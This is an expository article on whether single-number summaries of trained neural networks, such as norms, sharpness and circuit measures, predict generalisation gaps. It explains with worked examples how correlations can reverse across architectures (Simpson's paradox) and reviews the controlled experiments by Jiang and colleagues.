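# Do network-level summaries predict generalisation gaps? Correlations that reverse across architectures

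## What is summarised, what is predicted and how agreement is scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs. In practice, people want the right answers on new examples, and the ability to give them is called generalisation. Performance on the training examples is a poor guide to generalisation, because a large network can fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are random.

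A network-level summary is a single number computed from a whole trained network, such as the size of its weights or the curvature of its loss. To test whether a summary predicts generalisation, researchers compute it for many trained networks, measure how well each one generalises, and check whether the two quantities vary together. The result depends on what counts as generalising well, how the agreement is scored, and which networks are included. In some collections, the correlation has one sign across all the networks and the opposite sign among networks that share an architecture, meaning a layout of layers and connections.

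### The gap and other targets

The usual target is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen data from the same source. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) measures it as training accuracy minus test accuracy. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as test loss minus training loss, where loss is a penalty that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. Both gaps are positive when the network does worse on new data.

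A network with a small generalisation gap can still perform poorly. As an example, three hypothetical classifiers are tested on ordinary images and on shifted ones, such as blurred copies.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Training minus shifted | Test minus shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 60% | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 85% | 82% | 70% | 3 | 15 | 12 |
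| C | 60% | 59% | 55% | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A has the best test accuracy and the largest gap. B is the most accurate on the blurred images. C has the lowest accuracy everywhere and the smallest difference in each of the last three columns, because it has learned little and so its accuracy has little room to fall. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, distinguish these three differences and warn that choosing the smallest training-to-shifted gap can favour a less accurate network.

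Loss on new data equals training loss plus the gap, so ranking networks by even a perfectly predicted gap can put them in the wrong order when their training losses differ. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, encountered this problem with networks for molecular, protein and drug-response data. Their summary, computed from the networks' internal activity, kept a modest positive correlation with the gap on the molecular tasks (0.16 to 0.35) after they controlled for architecture and learning rate, but it gave no consistent advantage over ordinary validation data for choosing a network. On one protein task it favoured collapsed networks. In the typical pick, 99.8% of the units were dead and the output was nearly constant.

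One remedy is to hold training performance fixed. If every network reaches 100% training accuracy, the gap is 100 minus test accuracy, so ranking networks by gap or by test accuracy gives the same order. For this reason, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, stopped training at a fixed low loss. They found that even the tiny remaining differences in loss correlated with the gap. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), who organised a contest on the subject, report in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* that networks with the same architecture and regularisation, all at 100% training accuracy, can still differ in test accuracy by up to 20%.

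Matching models on training accuracy does not ensure that they perform equally well on shifted data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers that had nearly identical training and test accuracy but performed markedly differently on images of new classes. A summary can also predict one target well and another badly. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that scores that rank architectures without training them are much weaker predictors when the target is accuracy on shifted data.

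### The main families of summary

Weight norms measure scale, that is, how large the weights are. The simplest is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Another common summary uses the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Researchers multiply these norms across layers or average their logarithms. Learning theory gives a reason to expect small norms to go with small gaps. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews results in which a ratio of norm-based complexity to the network's margin (defined below) sets an upper limit on the gap.

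Cheng and colleagues describe a known defect of the parameter norm. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing the function the network computes or its generalisation gap. This rescaling can change the parameter norm enormously, but it does not affect the product of spectral norms.

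Shape summaries ignore overall size and describe how a weight matrix distributes its stretching among directions. For a matrix W with N rows, Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, compute the eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW / N

The eigenvalues are the squares of the factors by which the weight matrix W stretches its principal directions, divided by N. Doubling every weight multiplies all the eigenvalues by four, which changes the scale of their distribution but not its shape. Martin and Mahoney describe the shape with a fitted power-law exponent. Computing the norms or the exponent requires no training or test data, which matters to anyone who downloads a network without a record of how it was trained.

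Sharpness is how much the training loss L rises when one slightly perturbs the weights:

sharpness = average of L(w + ε) − L(w), over small random changes ε

If the loss is 0.01 and the average loss after perturbation is 0.25, the sharpness is 0.24. Some researchers use the worst perturbation instead of the average, or measure the curvature of the loss at a point. Cheng and colleagues make each perturbation proportional to the size of the weight it changes, to reduce the rescaling problem. In their experiments, the size of the perturbation mattered much more than the choice of curvature statistic, so two results about "sharpness" may concern different quantities.

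Output margins come from the scores that a classifier assigns to the possible labels. For one example, as *Neural Expansion* (2026) defines it,

margin = score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes

If a network scores the correct class 5.0, the runner-up 3.5 and a third class 1.0, the margin is 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5. The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues summarises the network by the tenth percentile of the margins over the training set, rather than the minimum, because a single odd example can determine the minimum. The 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues uses distances to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, measured at several layers. It divides each distance by the spread of that layer's activity to cancel the effect of rescaling.

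Effective dimension concerns activations, the values that a layer produces for a given input. Feed in a few thousand images, record the activations of one layer, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction. The effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal eigenvalues of 1 give 16/4 = 4, and a single nonzero eigenvalue gives 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3 because the variance is spread unevenly across the three directions. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, applies this formula, which needs no labels, to a network's final representation. Chou and colleagues use a related quantity that needs labels and gives more weight to the points that matter for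 telling classes apart.

Circuit measurements come from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on one task. Its size is an obvious thing to measure, for example as

circuit size = connections in the circuit / connections in the network

The denominator depends on the architecture, so comparing architectures already requires care. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts neurons instead. It ranks them by their contribution to grammatical agreement and takes the smallest top-ranked set that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the behaviour. In the language models studied, the size of this set tended to fall through early training while performance on the task stayed constant, so circuit size can vary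 considerably among networks that do the task equally well.

Other circuit summaries compare circuits with each other. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract one circuit for each class from each of two kinds of image, rate the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1, and compute

alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

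Suppose there are two classes, with same-class similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. The means are 0.8 and 0.2, and the difference between them is 0.6. The target in that work is accuracy on shifted data, not the generalisation gap.

### What the numbers are for

The most practical use of a summary is choosing among networks without test data. The contest organisers point out that when data are scarce, it is hard to set some aside for comparing candidates, and that an automated search over architectures could do without a validation set if a good summary existed. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one circuit measurement for choosing a vision model before deployment and another for monitoring it afterwards, both without labels.

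Classical theories of generalisation aimed both to guarantee performance and to explain it, as Zhang and Louis (2025) recount in *Position*. For large networks, most of the guarantees are vacuous because the upper limit on the error is higher than any error the network could make. The quantity used to calculate that limit may still rank networks correctly, which can be tested.

The most ambitious use of these summaries is to support a claim about what inside a network makes it generalise. Chou and colleagues are fairly careful about this, comparing their summaries to medical markers such as cholesterol, which physicians linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped the biology. A marker can predict an outcome without causing it. Jiang and colleagues explain in their 2019 study that a training setting may change both the summary and the gap while the summary itself has no effect on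 generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually shrinks the gap, and in that study it also seemed to increase several weight norms. Someone who saw only the norms and the gaps might conclude that large weights improve generalisation.

### Scoring the agreement

Suppose five networks have these values.

| Network | Summary | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
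| P | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 6 |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x for the summary, y for the gap and bars for averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The averages are 3 and 4. The products in the numerator sum to 9 and each sum of squares is 10, so r = 9/10 = 0.9. r can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear trend.

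R² is the share of the variation in the gap that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average gap)

The best straight line through the five points predicts a gap of 1.3 + 0.9x. Its squared errors add up to 1.9, and the squared deviations of the gaps from their mean add up to 10, which gives R² = 0.81, the square of r. Squaring removes the sign of r, so R² alone does not show whether the summary rises or falls with the gap.

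R² can drop below zero on networks that were not used to fit the line. For example, suppose the same line is applied to four new networks with summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps 6, 5, 4 and 3. The squared errors sum to about 21.7 and the squared deviations from the average gap sum to 5, so R² is about −3.3, far worse than guessing the average gap every time. The summary and the gap are still perfectly correlated in these four networks, but negatively (r = −1). To avoid overstating the fit, the 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues fits on 90% of its networks and scores on the remaining 10%, ten times. Such scores are erratic in small collections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) predicts one property of a circuit from others, and its best single structural measurement reaches a held-out R² of 0.41 over 60 circuits from several language models, but −0.20 over the 12 circuits from one of them.

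Kendall's τ uses only the order of the networks. Take every pair and check whether the network with the larger summary also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / all pairs

Five networks make ten pairs. In the table, the summary and the gap order every pair the same way except R and S, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If T's gap were 26 instead of 6, Pearson's r would fall to about 0.77, because the extreme point would make the relationship less linear, but τ would stay at 0.8. Spearman's ρ, which several of these studies report, is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it is also resistant to extreme values.

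*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) is a typical application. It trains an image classifier with different settings, such as learning rate and batch size, computes τ between the loss gap and each of a family of sharpness measures, and plots the measure with the highest correlation. Choosing the measure after seeing the gaps tends to overstate how well it would predict them on new networks.

A positive correlation with the generalisation gap means that larger values of the summary go with worse generalisation. Yadav instead correlates effective dimension with accuracy, so a positive correlation there means that larger values go with higher accuracy.

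### Model populations

Each of these scores depends on both the summary and the model population, which is the set of trained networks used to compute the score. Populations differ greatly. The main one in the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues comes from a single base design, with three options for each of seven choices (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), or 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Yadav instead collected 52 public image classifiers from 13 architecture families, with between 1.2 million and 306 million weights and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 networks of four architectures and report a rank correlation of 0.88 between circuit alignment and shifted accuracy across those networks.

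A correlation across a whole population can differ in size, and even in sign, from the correlation within its groups. Martin and Mahoney found such reversals when they separated the contest's networks by depth, and identified the pattern as a Simpson's paradox.

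## How a correlation reverses when groups are pooled

Combining groups can change the sign of a correlation even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a researcher trains nine networks, three with each of three architectures, and records each network's summary and generalisation gap.

| Architecture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9) | (2, 10) | (3, 11) | (2, 10) |
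| B | (4, 6) | (5, 7) | (6, 8) | (5, 7) |
| C | (7, 3) | (8, 4) | (9, 5) | (8, 4) |

Each pair lists the summary first and the gap second. Within every architecture, the gap rises by one point when the summary rises by one, so the correlation is +1. Across all nine networks, the correlation is −0.8 because the architectures with larger summary values have much smaller gaps.

### Splitting the correlation in two

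Network 1 of architecture A has a summary of 1, which is 4 below the overall mean of 5. That distance has two parts. The network is 1 below the mean of its own architecture, and that mean is 3 below the overall one. The same split works for every network, and for the gap as well as the summary:

distance from overall mean = distance from architecture mean + distance of architecture mean from overall mean

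The numerator of Pearson's r multiplies each network's distance from the overall mean on the summary by its distance from the overall mean on the gap, then adds up the products. Each distance has two parts, so each product expands into four terms. Two of these multiply a network's distance from its architecture mean by the architecture mean's distance from the overall mean. Both sum to zero within each architecture, because the distances from its mean sum to zero and the other factor is the same for all its networks. This leaves a between-architecture sum and a within-architecture sum.

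In the example, architecture A's mean is 3 below the overall average on the summary and 3 above it on the gap. The product of these deviations is −9, which gives −27 over A's three networks. Architecture B contributes 0 and C another −27, so the between-architecture sum is −54. Within each architecture the products are 1, 0 and 1, which gives 6 over the three architectures. The total is −54 + 6 = −48.

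Squared distances split the same way. For both the summary and the gap the total is 60, of which 54 lies between architectures and 6 within them. The between-group variance share, η², is therefore 54/60 = 0.9. Dividing the sum of products by the spread of the two quantities, as in Pearson's formula, gives a general identity:

ρ = η_X η_Y ρ_B + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) ρ_W

X is the summary and Y the gap. All three correlations are Pearson correlations. The pooled correlation ρ ignores the groups. The between-group correlation ρ_B is the correlation among the architecture means, counting each mean once for every network in the architecture. The within-group correlation ρ_W is what remains after subtracting each architecture's mean from its networks. Here ρ_B = −1 and ρ_W = +1, so

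ρ = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8

The sociologist W. S. Robinson published an equivalent formula, solved for ρ_B, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Researchers at the time often correlated the properties of places and drew conclusions about people. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show that such conclusions can be wrong. Among individuals, being born abroad had a correlation of +0.118 with being illiterate. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. The individual correlation is the pooled one here, so the within-division term must have outweighed the negative between-division term to make it positive. Similarly, a study that averages its networks by architecture and correlates the averages measures ρ_B, which may have a different sign from the correlation among individual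 networks.

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, gives a modern proof. The paper concerns maps, where the groups are zones such as counties, but the proof holds for any grouping of individual records. It also yields the exact condition for a Simpson-style reversal. The pooled and within-group correlations have opposite signs if and only if ρ_B and ρ_W have opposite signs and

η_X η_Y |ρ_B| > √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) |ρ_W|

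When the between-group share of variance is 0.9 for both variables, the pooled correlation takes the opposite sign to the within-group one if 0.9 |ρ_B| > 0.1 |ρ_W| and the two correlations have opposite signs. A between-group correlation of −0.12 is then enough to turn a perfect within-group correlation of +1 into a slightly negative pooled one. When both shares are 0.5, the pooled correlation takes the sign of the stronger correlation. When both are 0.2, the between-group correlation has to be more than four times as strong as the within-group one to reverse the sign.

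A pooled correlation can be large and still provide almost no information about the correlation within an architecture. When 90% of the variance of each quantity lies between architectures, any pooled correlation from −0.8 to +0.8 is compatible with any within-group correlation. Even a pooled correlation of +0.85 is compatible with a within-group correlation of −0.5, if the architecture means have a correlation of +1. The pooled correlation constrains the between-group correlation, ρ_B, much more tightly. With the same variance shares, a pooled value of −0.8 implies that ρ_B is between −1 and about −0.78. Huang proves a general limit on how far the pooled correlation and ρ_B can differ, and notes that it becomes uninformative when more than half of the variance of each quantity lies within groups.

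A simpler version holds for slopes. Let β be the slope of the line that best predicts the gap from the summary over all networks, β_B the slope through the architecture means and β_W the slope after subtracting those means. Then

β = η_X² β_B + (1 − η_X²) β_W

In the example, the pooled slope is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8. The two weights depend only on the summary's variance share and always add up to 1, so the pooled slope must lie between the other two slopes. A pooled correlation can fall outside the range of the other two correlations. Suppose a weight norm differs greatly between architectures (η_X² = 0.9) while the gap hardly does (η_Y² = 0.1). Both weights in the correlation identity are then √0.09 = 0.3, so even if the between-group and within-group correlations were both +1, the pooled correlation would be only 0.6. A pooled correlation may therefore be weak even when both relationships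 are strong and agree in sign, if their slopes differ.

### How the choice of architectures sets the sign

In the table, neighbouring architecture means are 3 apart on both quantities. If they were only 0.5 apart, with the same downward trend across architectures and the same pattern inside each one, the means would be (4.5, 7.5), (5, 7) and (5.5, 6.5).

| Distance between neighbouring means | η² of both quantities | Between-group term | Within-group term | Pooled ρ |
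|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

For a distance d, the pooled correlation is (1 − d²)/(1 + d²), which changes sign at d = 1. In every row, the between-group correlation is −1 and the within-group correlation is +1. The rows differ only in how dissimilar the architectures are, which depends on what the researcher chooses to train or download. Two careful studies of the same summary could report −0.8 and +0.6 solely because they chose different sets of architectures.

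Rank correlations can reverse too. The nine networks in the original example make 36 pairs. Nine pairs share an architecture, and in all of them the network with the larger summary also has the larger gap. In the other 27 pairs, the network with the larger summary has the smaller gap. Kendall's τ is therefore (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5. With more architectures, pairs from the same architecture become a small minority. Thirteen architectures with four networks each give 1,326 pairs, of which 78, or about 6%, share an architecture.

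The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the probability of a reversal was below 3% for simple random tables of counts. I don't find that figure very reassuring here, because collections of networks aren't random. Researchers often include very different architectures on purpose, which tends to raise η².

The within-group correlation also needs care, because it combines all the groups into one number and gives more weight to groups whose networks are more spread out. Suppose three architectures have three networks each. In two of them, the networks are spaced one unit apart on both quantities and the correlation is +1. In the third, they are spaced three units apart and the correlation is −1. After subtracting each architecture's means, the products sum to 2 + 2 − 18 = −14 and the squares sum to 2 + 2 + 18 =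 22 for each quantity. The within-group correlation is therefore −14/22, or about −0.64, although two of the three architectures have a perfect positive correlation.

Writers disagree about whether to call such mixed cases Simpson's paradox. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, include cases where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term for associations that change in all the subgroups, and calls disagreement between subgroups interaction. The distinction matters for networks because, if a summary rises with the gap in one architecture and falls with it in another, there is no single within-group trend to recover, and one should report the architectures separately.

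Whether a correlation reverses also depends on how the networks are grouped. Suppose the three columns of the original table are three learning rates, so that each architecture appears once at each rate. Grouping by learning rate puts (1, 9), (4, 6) and (7, 3) in one group, and each of the other two columns forms another. The correlation inside every group is now −1. The group means are (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 8), with a correlation of +1 and a variance share of only 0.1. The pooled correlation is still −0.8, since 0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, but it now has the same sign as the correlation within each group. Both groupings describe the networks correctly. The summary and the gap move in the same direction when the learning rate changes within an architecture, and in opposite directions when the architecture changes at a fixed learning rate.

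### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Groups defined by architecture or learning rate are fixed before anyone measures a gap. Sometimes, however, an analyst plots the summary against the gap, picks out apparent clusters, and computes correlations within or between them. Huang proves that these correlations can have little to do with the original relationship. With three or more groups of any chosen sizes, the analyst can assign members so that the between-group correlation takes any value from −1 to +1. With two groups it can only be −1 or +1, because the two group means always lie on a line.

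To prove this, one first chooses group means that are slightly displaced from the overall mean and line up in the desired direction, then finds groups with those means. The displacements can be tiny, so the between-group correlation can be strong even when the groups differ little. In one check, Huang divided two million simulated points with a correlation of 0.6 into three groups, aiming for between-group correlations of −0.95, 0 and 0.95. The results were −0.943, 0.013 and 0.952.

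The theorem assumes a continuous population, which can be divided as finely as one likes, and two quantities that are not exactly linearly related. A few dozen networks can only be divided into whole networks, and Huang proves nothing quantitative about such small collections. The theorem is therefore a warning for network research and does not apply to it literally. Still, 30 networks can form three groups of ten in more than 900 billion ways, so a search among them has many chances to find a striking result.

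Regrouping changes how the identity splits the pooled correlation into two terms, but not the pooled correlation itself, which doesn't depend on the groups. This is a reason to report η² beside any between-group correlation. If the groups account for 1% of the variance in each quantity, even a between-group correlation of −1 contributes only −0.01 to the pooled value. When the grouping depends on the data, Huang recommends returning to the individual records or reporting results over many admissible groupings. For networks, the easiest precaution is to fix the groups before computing any gaps.

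Clustering on the outcome causes a further problem, because it can create trends inside the clusters. Take nine networks whose summary and gap are completely unrelated, one for each combination of the values 1, 2 and 3. Sort them by the sum of the two numbers:

- sum of 2 or 3: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1)
- sum of 4: (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1)
- sum of 5 or 6: (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3)

The pooled correlation is 0, but the correlations inside the clusters are −0.5, −1 and −0.5. Among networks with a similar sum of summary and gap, those with a larger summary must tend to have a smaller gap. With the same method, adding a second network at (1, 1) and another at (3, 3) produces a full reversal, because the pooled correlation rises to +0.25 while the correlation inside every cluster remains negative. An algorithm that clusters points by their position in the scatter plot also uses both quantities, so its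 clusters can have negative trends too.

American students grouped by school grade are a real example of groups that depend on something close to the outcome, in this case test scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002. But the average fell within every grade group, for example from 619 to 607 for A+ students and from 434 to 424 for C students. Grade inflation can account for this. As schools graded more generously, the best students in each group moved up to the next one, where they were weaker than the existing members. This lowered both groups' averages without lowering anyone's score. Someone who sorts networks into "good" and "bad" generalisers and then looks for trends within each class could be misled in the same way.

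Teng and Lin's algorithm automatically splits a dataset again and again to find subgroups where an effect differs from the overall trend, but the user must still supply suitable variables to split on. Teng and Lin exclude variables that are effects of both quantities under study, because grouping by them can bias the result.

### Which correlation is the right one

Whether a larger summary predicts a smaller gap depends on which networks are being compared. In the original example, a person choosing between architectures should prefer a larger summary, and a person tuning architecture B should prefer a smaller one. Within each architecture, the gap is exactly the summary plus a constant, which is 8 in A, 2 in B and −4 in C. These formulas can't be used to predict the gap for a fourth architecture, because its constant is unknown. The pooled line can be used to make a guess, though it accounts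 for only 64% of the variation.

Claims about causes are harder. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, considered a medical treatment given to 40 of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. Yet treated patients recovered more often among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). Women recovered less often and made up most of the treated group, which hid the benefit. Simpson concluded that the separate tables gave the sensible answer. In a second example, dividing a pack of cards by a contrived rule created an association between two unrelated features, and Simpson preferred the combined table.

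Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains the difference by what causes what. In the medical example, sex affects both who receives the treatment and who recovers. In the card example, the grouping variable is an effect of both features, as the sum was in the clustering example above. Pearl's back-door criterion allows grouping by Z to estimate the effect of X on Y if Z is not an effect of X and if holding Z fixed blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such paths carry associations that do not come from X's influence.

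Architecture usually meets the first requirement. A designer sets the depth and width before training, so the final weight norm cannot have caused them. But depth and width can affect both the norm and the gap, which makes architecture a common cause. Someone asking whether the norm itself influences the gap should therefore compare networks that share an architecture. The same question arises for the contest networks whose correlation reversed when Martin and Mahoney separated them by depth, and for circuit measurements that vary with model size.

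Grouping can mislead when the grouping variable lies on the causal path. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, reduces the generalisation gap, and suppose it does so entirely by lowering the weight norm. Grouping the networks by their final norm would hold that norm fixed, so weight decay would appear to have no effect within each group. The researcher should therefore leave the norm groups pooled, but may still need to account for differences in architecture.

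Whether to pool groups depends as much on the question as on the causal diagram. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of contraceptive pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. Researchers need to separate women by whether they became pregnant to isolate the chemical's effect, but should not do so to find the pills' overall effect. Correlations alone cannot determine which question to ask or which diagram is correct. Any data produced by a common cause of two variables could also have come from a system in which that cause instead lies on the causal path between them.

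Grouping by architecture is not always enough. The within-group correlation still mixes any effect of the summary with the effects of training settings such as dropout. Pearl notes that in some systems neither the combined nor the separate data give the correct effect. Grouping by more variables does not necessarily bring the estimate steadily closer to the truth. In one of Pearl's hypothetical examples, students who smoke get better grades overall, worse grades within every age group, and better grades again within groups of the same age and parental income. Dividing networks by architecture, then optimiser, then learning rate could reverse a correlation in the same way.

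Some philosophers think Pearl's account explains too few of the cases. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that a reversal can be purely arithmetical. They imagine two bags of marbles in which big marbles are more often red than small ones within each bag, but less often red when the bags are mixed. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, accept the example but doubt that it matters much in practice. If size had nothing to do with the choice of bag, an imbalance as large as the example's would occur less than one time in a million. If someone had sorted the marbles by size and colour, the bag would be an effect of both, and the reversal would need a causal explanation.

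Dong and colleagues do think that reversals without confounding occur in practice, and the causes they describe all seem relevant to networks. One is chance in small groups. They give an example from evolution, in which the few founders of a new population may happen to have an unusual mix of traits. Similar imbalances can easily arise by chance with only three or four networks per architecture.

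Pooling can also produce a misleading correlation when observations depend on one another. Dong and colleagues describe 20 American children whose heights are measured each year for six years, and 20 Chinese children who take a mathematics test each year. In any one year, the heights and scores are unrelated. Over six years they correlate strongly, because the American children grow while the Chinese children learn. The same can happen with checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. If the weight norm and the generalisation gap both rise during training, pooling the checkpoints will produce a positive correlation, even if networks with larger norms don't have larger gaps at any given step.

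The objection I find most serious is that a summary can add up unlike things. Total cholesterol includes one component that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. Dong and colleagues show with invented data that total cholesterol can be unrelated to disease overall and still appear harmful at every level of the protective component. They blame the choice of variable, because "the effect of total cholesterol" depends on which component changes and so has no definite value. Huang makes a similar point with two units, where raising the first raises the outcome by twice as much and raising the second does nothing. Lowering their average by 1 can then lower the outcome by 0, 1 or 2, depending on how each unit changes. A parameter norm also adds up many different weights, and rescaling ReLU layers can reduce it without changing the gap. Even a perfectly controlled comparison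 within one architecture would therefore have to specify how the norm changed in order to determine the effect on the gap.

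## Controlled experiments that change one training setting at a time

Before 2019, researchers usually tested a new summary on a few networks, often varying only one or two settings. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 summaries on over 10,000 networks. All were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and shared one design of stacked, identical blocks of layers. The researchers trained the main collection to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The results were consistent when they repeated the training five times, and once more on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

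### Comparing networks that differ in one setting

The main collection covers every combination of seven settings with three choices each. Fixing six settings leaves three networks that differ only in the seventh, such as depth (two, four or eight blocks). These three networks have their own Kendall's τ.

The other six settings have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so there are 729 such trios for depth. The average τ over these trios is the score for depth, ψ. Jiang and colleagues do the same for each setting and average the seven scores:

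Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

Ψ, the granulated Kendall coefficient, is meant to stop one influential setting from producing a good score by itself. A summary that recorded a network's depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a pooled τ of 0.362, because depth has a strong effect on the gap in this collection. Its Ψ would be only 0.11, because it would contain no information about the other six settings.

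Two of the seven settings, depth and width, change the architecture. The table separates them from the five training settings that do not (batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser and weight decay), whose results are averaged.

| Summary | Five training settings | Depth | Width | Ψ | Pooled τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
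| Path norm | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Fisher-Rao metric | 0.29 | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Parameter norm | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Number of weights | 0 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.55 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.38 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.54 |

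The leading summary is a form of sharpness, which Cheng and colleagues later paired with measures of complexity. It is the inverse of the largest perturbation, in proportion to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction, so a sharper network has a higher value. Its score was positive for all seven settings. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This noisy ranking had a Ψ of 0.49, slightly below that of sharpness, but a much higher pooled τ of 0.71.

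In these networks, a larger spectral-norm bound went with a smaller generalisation gap for every training setting, whereas learning theory suggests it should go with a larger one.

Two rows show opposing trends that could produce a Simpson-style reversal. Networks that end up further from their initial weights tend to have smaller gaps when only training settings change (−0.55) but larger gaps when only depth changes (0.53). The Fisher-Rao metric, which weighs each parameter by its effect on the network's output, has the opposite pattern, and its pooled τ is close to zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may capture single changes but not interactions between settings. A simpler explanation is that the trend across depths cancels the trends within each depth.

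### Conditioning on the settings

Even within a trio, the setting that varies may change the summary and the gap separately, as with dropout and weight norms. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a score that uses conditional mutual information. For any two networks, mutual information measures how much knowing which has the larger summary reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap.

Now suppose that depth influences both quantities. Among pairs with the same two depths, such as two blocks against eight, differences in depth can no longer explain why some pairs agree and others do not. Any remaining information must have another source. The score divides this information by the remaining uncertainty about which gap is larger:

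score = minimum over S of I(summary order; gap order | S) / H(gap order | S)

S is a set of at most two settings whose values are known for both networks, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty. Because the score is a minimum, a summary must remain informative whichever two settings one accounts for. Sharpness again scored highest, at 0.054. Ranking networks by the true gap with noise of five percentage points scored 0.050, and the number of weights scored 0.

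The spectral-norm bound scored surprisingly well, at 0.036 compared with 0.024 for the path norm, because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship. Much of the bound's information was about depth, since its score was about 0.23 when only weight decay was known but 0.08 when only depth was known.

If three or more settings influence both the summary and the generalisation gap, accounting for two of them leaves the others uncontrolled. Accounting for all seven doesn't solve this, because the order of the gaps is then fully determined, so the summary can give no further information about it. Jiang and colleagues call their approach a small step towards finding causes. A later contest used the same scores on other networks.

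### Scoring a summary by its worst comparison

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should hold under all the conditions it is meant to cover. The paper therefore scores each summary by its worst result rather than its average, which can hide complete failures.

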